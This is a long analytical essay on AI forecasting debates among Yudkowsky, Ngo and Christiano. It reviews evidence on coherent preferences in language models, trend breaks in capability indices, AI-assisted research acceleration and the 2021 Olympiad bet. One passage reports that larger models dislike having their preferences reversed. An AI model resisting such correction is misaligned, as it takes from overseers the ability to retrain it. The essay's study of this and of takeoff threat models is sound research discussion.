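Yudkowsky said that there were few of these, because people had already made a shallow version of every deep prediction. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically implies this, but a sceptic dismisses it as common sense. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people will want some things more than others, consider some events more likely than others, and prefer actions likely to get them what they want. If a regulation stops somebody from making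 money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another.

Ngo objected that any theory can fit facts people already know. He expected a theory with such strong implications about things nobody can yet check to also make surprising predictions about things people can check now. He said that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits old data, and that falsifiable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that theories do not all fit the past equally well if people derive their implications correctly. Ngo answered that he wanted to check whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly.

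Yudkowsky then said there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will rely on some unstated theory instead. Ngo thought the lack of examples made it a bigger problem that nobody had used Yudkowsky's theory to predict anything about either one.

They also disagreed about what kind of theory it was. Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories too. Ngo said they were, and that probability had made successful predictions through the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success. He thought that would be too easy, and would have little to do with whether AGI contains anything like expected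 utility. He was right, but the same reasoning weakens his own case, because mathematics can be true and useful everywhere without showing which physical systems behave as it describes.

Yudkowsky then conceded that his argument did not have the standing of thermodynamics. "If this was a matter of thermodynamics, I wouldn't even be talking like this," he said. He would just tell the inventor of a perpetual motion machine that nobody can build one. He reserves that much confidence for formal theories that have made detailed, correct predictions. Otherwise he says how things look to him and stays alert for surprises, like someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north without pretending to have a map. Ngo said he wasn't asking for helplessness, but he thought the lack of predictions was a large warning sign that Yudkowsky was ignoring.

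The concession is hard to reconcile with how little Yudkowsky allows for error elsewhere. Earlier in the same conversation, he put the chance of rescue by some unexpected good development at less than 10 per cent. He attributed much of this pessimism to how unprepared people were to use such a development, so the number doesn't measure his confidence in the theory alone.

In a later comment, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was wrongly putting probability theory in the same category as Newton's theory of gravity. He compared it instead to calculus, which nobody expects to predict a planet. He thought the proper question was how we know that a real thing is close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined outside a few special cases, or was closer to a suggestive metaphor. He said he could question the terms of fluid dynamics in the same way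 if somebody applied them to the economy because money "flows".

Another reader, who had seen no data on the question, made an advance prediction about bacteria. If the theory applies to them, biologists should be able to assign a value to each chemical in a cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Such values can exist only if the cell doesn't use energy to turn one chemical into another and back again, which would be the biological version of a money pump. If biologists found an exception, they would look for a hidden use, and the theory would be in doubt if there wasn't one. Ngo wanted this kind of test, but success with bacteria wouldn't settle what AI training produces.

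### What supports a conservation law

The forum user dxu defended Yudkowsky by explaining why physicists trust thermodynamics so much. Conservation of energy follows from Emmy Noether's theorem, which connects conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics. For energy, the symmetry is that the laws don't change over time.

A simple case shows how this works. Let a particle of mass *m* have position *x* and velocity *v*, and let *V*(*x*, *t*) be its potential energy. Its total energy is *E* = ½*mv*² + *V*, which changes at the rate

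d*E*/d*t* = *v* (*m* d*v*/d*t* + ∂*V*/∂*x*) + ∂*V*/∂*t*.

Newton's second law makes the bracket zero, which leaves only ∂*V*/∂*t*. If the rule for the forces doesn't change with time, that term is also zero, and the energy stays constant.

Experiments support the law independently. When a nucleus captures a neutron, some mass disappears and radiation comes out. In 2005 physicists compared the missing mass with the energy of the radiation, and the two agreed to better than one part in a million. The law has also passed the kind of test Ngo had in mind. Energy seemed to go missing in one type of radioactive decay, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried it away. Physicists detected the particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

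Physicists also know where the law of conservation of energy stops applying. Light from distant galaxies loses energy as the universe expands, and in general there is no total energy that stays constant. The law doesn't apply here because its derivation assumes conditions that stay the same over time, which isn't true of an expanding universe.

The coherence claim is derived from axioms that an AI may not satisfy. A closer comparison is the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase. As dxu points out, this law follows from the universe having begun in a highly ordered state. Physicists need evidence of that initial state as well as the mathematics, and they have plenty of evidence. For AI, the corresponding fact would be that training produces stable and fairly complete preferences about outcomes.

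According to dxu, critics of a deep theory should have to identify the specific feature of AI that makes the theory fail, and can't just complain about missing predictions. Ngo replied that this misplaces the burden of proof. People have also proposed deep theories that connect AGI with capitalism or symbolic logic, and a reader who believed each of them until somebody refuted it would believe far too much. Ngo accepted that utility theory is a useful way of looking at AI, but Yudkowsky's argument requires it to be more fundamental than that. Ngo's position is stronger, because the dispute is about whether AI fits the axioms, and only facts about AI can settle it.

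### Whether larger models have more orderly preferences

Yudkowsky gave Ngo one advance prediction about AI. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and combine those weights to choose between plans. Researchers can now look for signs of this in language models.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, swapped the order of the options, and counted the answers. They then gave each event *x* an average utility μ(*x*) with some random variation σ²(*x*), so that the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

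Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts answers that the researchers did not use to fit it, the more the model's choices resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three events formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three events are circular. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as the theorem requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which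 painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also built 20 small scenarios in which one state is more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. The larger the model, the more it valued states according to the outcomes they led to, but this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Larger models also disliked the idea of their preferences being reversed in future, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

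These results favour Yudkowsky's prediction over the view that language models only repeat scattered opinions. But the test could not have found the gaps that Thornley describes, because each model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers took more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. A better test would improve one option slightly and check whether the model then always chooses it, as in the example of the egg and the album. The models also mostly stated preferences, which need not guide what they do as agents.

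One of the findings goes against growing coherence. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to 60 months later. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve fit their answers better and an exponential curve fit them worse. Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent's preferences change as the dates get closer. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1*n* when the money is *n* months away. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 next month, which is worth only $955 to it. But it prefers $1,050 in 61 months to $1,000 in 60 months, because it values them at $148 and $143 today. It might pay a little today to get the later sum, and pay again in five years to switch back. People discount the future in a similar way, so larger models may be learning to imitate human preferences, including the inconsistent ones.

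### Whether long tasks make models less consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether AI fails by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divided a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and defined error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If its answers vary but are right on average, it is 1.

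In most of its tests, the team took at least 30 samples for each question or task. The tests covered science and general knowledge, programming problems and AI safety questions. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Since this might only reflect that hard questions need more thought, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate.

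Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or slightly more inconsistent, but this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that larger models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

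The measure can mislead because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.01 and 0.03. The large model makes a tenth of the error, but its error-incoherence is 75 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small model. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM makes this objection and adds that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition. He also points out that the small models in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and promised a revision, which now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

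Long attempts may vary more than short ones for another reason. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

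The team also found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. With 32 attempts, the error-incoherence of the large model in the example would fall from 75 per cent to about 9 per cent. The researchers note that averaging won't work for irreversible actions. Still, the result shows that a system that combines many attempts need not be as inconsistent as a single attempt.

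The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes in a stable order and still carry out a long plan unreliably, as many people do. Neither study included a much more direct test of the forecast, which would be to follow an AI agent over months and see whether it kept pursuing the same outcome when circumstances changed.

### A constraint, a tendency or a forecast

If a forecaster knows that an AI's preferences satisfy the axioms and concern only final outcomes, the theorems alone rule out circular trades and many other patterns of choice. But the forecaster can't infer from the axioms how capable the AI is. A chess program that always picks the move with the highest expected score maximizes expected utility within its game, but it can't do anything except play chess. In the discussion of RobertM's critique, a commenter suggested that Google is less coherent now than when it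 had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable.

Combined with facts about training, the constraint implies a tendency. Developers who reward results will usually penalize waste, so their systems should become more consistent about whatever affects the reward. The strength of this pressure depends on how much reward a system loses by being inconsistent. A system that wastes effort on one task in a hundred loses little, so training does little to correct it. This suggests that consistency will improve gradually, and faster in areas where mistakes lose more reward. Preferential gaps could also survive wherever they don't reduce the reward.

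A forecast would also require an estimate of how quickly AI gains the ability to act on its preferences over long periods. The coherence theorems include no date or level of ability at which anything changes, so they do not imply a sudden break. They are equally compatible with Christiano's gradual takeoff, in which AI systems could become steadily more capable and more consistent together.

Yudkowsky has an argument that could connect coherence with a jump. Ngo suggested that people pursue goals in modern surroundings only because they can reflect on what they want, or because those surroundings resemble the ones they evolved in. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that a simple pattern can spread to situations only weakly similar to those where it arose. On this view, an AI might learn to pursue outcomes consistently while writing software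 and soon do so everywhere.

This is a claim about how neural networks learn, and no theorem about rational choice establishes it. Researchers could test it by measuring one model's consistency separately in programming, negotiation and scientific work throughout its training. The results would support Yudkowsky if the model became consistent in all three at about the same time despite getting practice in only one, and Ngo if each area improved only with its own practice.

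## Whether trends fail when the process changes

Yudkowsky objects to extrapolation because a fitted trend is reliable only while the process behind it stays the same, and the events people most need to predict are changes in that process, or regime changes. For example, he suggests that consistency learned in one area could spread quickly to all the others. If so, a graph of earlier AI systems would contain no sign of it.

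Extrapolation can be very accurate while the process stays the same. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The small runs used the same methods as the large one, so little changed except the scale.

Processor clock speeds also followed a steady trend until the process changed. Intel's processors went from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Ten more years at that rate would have taken them past 100 gigahertz, but they reached only about 4. Transistors had become so small that they leaked current, and chips overheated if engineers ran them much faster.

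### What a good fit cannot test

A curve fitted to processor clock speeds in 2003 would have matched the data very well, but those data could not have shown whether the trend would continue. A forecaster who expected it to continue indefinitely and one who expected it to break in 2005 would have given the same probability to every earlier point. Holding back recent data and checking whether the curve predicts them is a better test, but it too can detect only breaks that have already happened.

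A smooth record is weak evidence against a break at an unknown time, but it is not evidence against a break predicted to follow a particular event that hasn't occurred yet. The data therefore neither refute nor support the theory-first position.

The objection also isn't enough to predict when a trend will break or in which direction. Clock speeds fell below their trend when the process changed, while the power of explosives rose above its trend. To make a forecast, somebody has to identify the process, what will change it, and whether progress will then be faster or slower.

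### AlphaGo and earlier Go programs

Go is the best candidate for a jump in a measured AI series, because Christiano estimates that AlphaGo's successor was about ten years ahead of trend. Earlier Go programs mostly searched through possible moves and judged positions by playing out many partly random games. DeepMind added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning, trained them partly on games the program played against itself, and used far more computing power.

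The table uses the ratings DeepMind published in 2017. Its last column divides each gain by 200 Elo points a year, the earlier rate in Christiano's calculation.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Years of progress since the row above, at the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best program of 2012 | 2012 | About 2,000 | |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.7 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 3.0 |
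| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.6 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, was only about two years ahead of trend. Christiano, measuring in handicap stones, thought it was almost on schedule. Most of the lead came over the next two years, when the program could already beat a professional. Ratings checked every five years would show a jump, but checked every few months they would show a very steep slope.

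Yudkowsky thought the rise from strong amateur to top professional in four years was enormous, and he suspected that the 2012 programs had earned their amateur rank only under narrow conditions. If so, the jump was larger than it appears in the table. But ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate its gains.

The break in the trend is real, but DeepMind changed the method, budget and hardware at about the same time. The ratings therefore can't show whether a new idea or a large laboratory's arrival in a small field caused the break.

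### Epoch's index in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of a small field by combining more than fifty tests. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards.

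The evidence for a change is good but not overwhelming. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines beat one 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on how strictly the comparison penalised extra parameters. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch did not test the lines against a smooth exponential, and it acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

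The usual explanation is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break and just outside its 90 per cent interval. The method of fitting may explain the gap. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump. If the record had jumped by *J* points in September and then followed the steeper line, that line would cross the old one

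*J* / (15.5 − 8.3) years

before the jump. A jump of three points gives five months. From September onwards, the data would look the same as if the slope had simply changed in April.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it compared eight types of curve, fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. For the index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

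Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, which may be why progress did not speed up. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change.

The index therefore probably contains both a kink and a small jump. Its record score rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in December, when OpenAI released the full o1. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about 14 months instead of seven, so o1 was roughly seven months ahead of the old trend, far short of even a moderate discontinuity.

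Epoch AI later estimated that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained only 6. This supports the theory-first claim about processes, because models built the old way stayed near their old trend while the new way of building them produced a different one. However, several things changed within a few months, including how much computing power models use while answering, so Epoch can't say how much of the acceleration came from training for reasoning alone.

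### METR's time horizon

The same change appears in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to just over three and a half. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, which includes some of the slower growth.

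This is a large kink. Over two years, growth at the old rate multiplies the horizon by 9, while growth at the new rate multiplies it by 100. No single model needed a much longer horizon than the previous one to produce that difference.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* also uses a change of process to predict a slowdown, with growth falling back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of a company's compute and its share grows tenfold a year. After two years it will use all the company's compute, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. Theory can therefore predict that a trend will bend downwards as well as upwards.

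METR's graph has become less able to reveal a jump as AI has improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR later added longer tasks, but it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable even on the enlarged set. If a system can already do nearly all the tasks, making it ten times better barely changes its score. Revising the task set can also change the estimated trend. The estimated growth changed slightly when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the enlarged set and new testing software, although most models stayed within their earlier margins of error.

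Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in a further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the faster trend continued past the old measurement limit without another visible break.

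The update also covered work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A steady trend on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to progress in the parts of research that depend on judgement.

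### Why one test jumps and an index does not

Individual tests often jump even when the index stays smooth. In its mathematics index, Epoch assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for each point on an index that rises by 14 points a year. The chance of success then goes from 5 to 95 per cent in about 12 points, or ten months. If all the questions in a test are about equally hard, the whole test can go from nearly hopeless to nearly solved within a year, although ability has risen at a constant rate. An index combines tests of different difficulty, so some are starting to rise as others level off.

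Tasks with many steps behave similarly. If each step of a 50-step task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^50.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on 50 steps | Number of steps that succeed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

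Raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent takes the system from almost useless to succeeding more often than not. If the error rate halves every four months, that improvement takes about 13 months. Each halving also roughly doubles the figure in the last column. This may be one reason time horizons grow steadily while scores on particular long tasks rise suddenly.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a car that handles 99 per cent of road situations has almost no economic value. The table supports his view that the impact comes late, but somebody who measured the error rate at each step could have predicted when the car would become useful. The prediction would be less reliable in practice because steps aren't independent. An agent that notices its own mistakes can do better than the table predicts, while one that misunderstands the goal will get every step wrong.

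### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases of what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On some tests, scores stayed near chance as models grew, until the largest models did far better. Forecasters could not have extrapolated the improvement from the smaller models' scores, so the cases looked like strong evidence for the theory-first side.

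Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that researchers had created many of these jumps by their choice of metric. To get a long sum right, for example, a model has to get every digit right, so its score behaves like *p*^50 with fewer steps. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics. One gave no credit unless the whole answer matched, and the other gave none unless the model ranked the correct option first. The team also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a similarly strict metric.

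This explanation does not cover every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even when the metric gives partial credit. The strict score also matters to anyone who needs the sum to be correct. Schaeffer's result is still useful to forecasters because it suggests they can often find a smoother measure that gives earlier warning.

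Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, rose suddenly in 2026. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent at its release in March, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September. The rise is nearly a straight line when each score *s* is plotted as its log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The log-odds are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of about 1.1 a month until July and 1.0 a month afterwards. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the apparent jump depends on the scale.

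GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 the same day, with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* defines a harness as the software around a model that assembles its prompts, manages its memory, gives it tools and helps it recover from errors. For comparisons with other models, the foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score from its standard harness. A graph that mixed the two scores would show a jump of 37 percentage points without a new model. But the gain from better memory management was real, and someone who tracked only models would have missed it.

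The choice of scale affects an index too. *General capability*, a forum post, compares Epoch's index to IQ because in both the size of each interval depends on modelling assumptions. Stretching the upper part of the scale turns a constant slope into an acceleration without changing the order of the models. The 2024 kink is more convincing because it also appears in METR's horizons, which use a familiar unit. But both series rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they don't independently confirm a general speed-up.

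### A second change of slope, inside Anthropic

The change in 2024 came from a new way of training models. Since then, AI may have begun to change the research process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility using internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

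The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the trend includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that the earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

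METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI assistance, but it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the slope changed. Those other causes may have started the acceleration that AI is now sustaining.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of change occurred. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, the pace has increased, but Globaia notes that the data fit both a one-time increase and a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

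The next year or so should help distinguish these possibilities. If Mythos was a single step, Anthropic's models should gain about 15 points in 2027. If the faster pace holds, they should gain about 30. Under the AI Futures model of a feedback loop, they would gain 60 to 75, equal to four to five years of progress at the old rate. These predictions are far enough apart that even a noisy index could distinguish them, provided its tests remain hard enough.

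Progress on the index may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's tests of six models on tasks its own staff do. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph implied. A change in training can stop a measure from tracking the ability people want to know about, even if the measure stays on trend. For example, when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, scores on such problems may rise faster than the ability to do messier work.

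### Changes the trends absorbed

The next table converts these breaks into years of progress at the old rate.

| Series | Shape of the break | Lead over the old trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go programs, 2012–2017 | Jump, spread over several versions | About 10 years, by Christiano's estimate |
| Epoch's index, from 2024 | Kink, probably with a small jump | 1.7 years after two years |
| METR's time horizon, from 2024 | Kink | 2.2 years after two years |
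| Anthropic's index, from October 2025 | Probably a kink | 0.9 years after one year |

Trend-first forecasters can reply that the broad series continued through several changes of method. METR's data begin with GPT-2 in 2019. Since then, developers have built vastly larger networks, trained them on human feedback, taught them to reason at length and given them tools, yet the slope has changed substantially only once. Someone who kept using the old line would have been badly wrong within two years, but could have noticed the error and fitted a new line. The only lead of about ten years came from Go, a narrow field with few competitors.

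Theory-first forecasters answer that none of these changes was the threshold in question. In every case people still chose the research directions and did most of the research. The record is good evidence about what happens when human researchers find a better method, but weaker evidence about what happens when AI replaces them. A smooth aggregate measure can also hide an abrupt change inside a model. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models suddenly learn, early in training, to look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The models' ability to use earlier text improves sharply at that point, but the overall training loss shows only a small bump.

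In 2021, Christiano proposed a trend for the disputed threshold. He guessed that the time an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help would halve each year. Cotra pointed out that this time might be infinite for a system such as GPT-3. She suggested that Christiano expected it to fall from infinity to a large finite number and then keep shrinking, while Yudkowsky expected it to fall straight to a small one. Christiano agreed that this was probably his main disagreement with Yudkowsky.

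On both views the process changes when the time first becomes finite, and none of the existing series can show how long that time will be. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". A more useful series would record how much each new system can improve a model with a fixed budget and no human help. METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun are a small start. If such results rose gradually over several generations of AI, Christiano's forecast would become much more plausible, while a sudden rise from almost nothing would favour Yudkowsky's.

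## How the forecasts made since 2021 have fared

Nobody yet publishes regular data on how well AI improves itself, but Christiano, Yudkowsky and several groups of forecasters have made other predictions since 2021, and the dates for some have passed. The clearest of these predictions is about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six hard problems.

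### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16 per cent, and Christiano 8 per cent, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano restated the terms early the next year in a post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. He also gave a probability of 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem. They had looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he would be taking a risk too, but found none that would resolve before the end of the world.

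In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, earning 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

The usual way to score such a bet is to compare the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. A gold medal gives Yudkowsky

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have received

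log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. He stood to gain so little because neither man would have been surprised by a failure.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so somebody who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano suggested this adjustment but later withdrew it as advice, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter would have changed the odds by only 5 per cent. Even if each result counted for a full bit, moving from even odds to 100 to 1 would take about seven independent results like this one.

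Yudkowsky's forecast was also too low. His 16 per cent implied odds of more than five to one against success, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 1.6 bits better. One commenter gave a higher probability, 30 per cent, and another had bet a play-money market on the question down from 58 per cent to 40. A third thought most people working in deep learning would give more than 16 per cent.

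Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He thought a medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than the steady growth of models does. Together with his 8 per cent forecast for a medal, the takeoff figures imply that he gave a medal a 13 per cent chance if takeoff was going to be hard and a 6 per cent chance otherwise. Without a medal, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen only to about 28 per cent.

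He added that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own terms he would not update all the way to 50 per cent.

He expected the result to provide little evidence about how well trend extrapolation works, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also thought it would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. He wrote this more than three years before he lost, so it was not an excuse made after the fact.

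### How hard the problems were

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little new ability. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50, a rating only two other problems since 2000 had reached. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think system had solved one rated 30 from an American contest. The 2025 IMO had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so the results could not show where in that range the new models would have failed.

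Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and the five proofs contained no logical gaps. The advance matters outside mathematics because much other work is as hard to check as a proof written in ordinary language, which no program can check automatically.

In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest had explained how this might happen. He thought Christiano had put the two probabilities too close together, because in some years fairly mechanical methods can solve most of the problems. On the 2015 exam, for example, a machine might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6. In 2025, the AI systems scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, but they were general language models, while he had imagined programs specialised for particular kinds of problem.

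Christiano's other forecast, about the hardest problem, was nearly wrong. In 2024, Google's systems solved problem 6, which only a handful of contestants solved. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Both were true that year, and the systems failed to solve problem 3. They also took up to three days on some of their proofs.

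Those 2024 systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. A rise from 28 to 35 points in a year is fast but not a jump, so Christiano's error about when AI would win gold is only weak evidence that he was wrong about continuity.

### The other predictions of 2021

Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These were average programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the end, and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano accepted only the prediction about the economy. He did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger from powerful AI. He said he probably considered $1 billion training runs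 much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that runs of about that size were under way, but nobody can score this disagreement because Yudkowsky had given no probability.

Most of the other statements have the same defect. The table therefore gives a direction, not a score.

| Prediction | Author | Outcome so far | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
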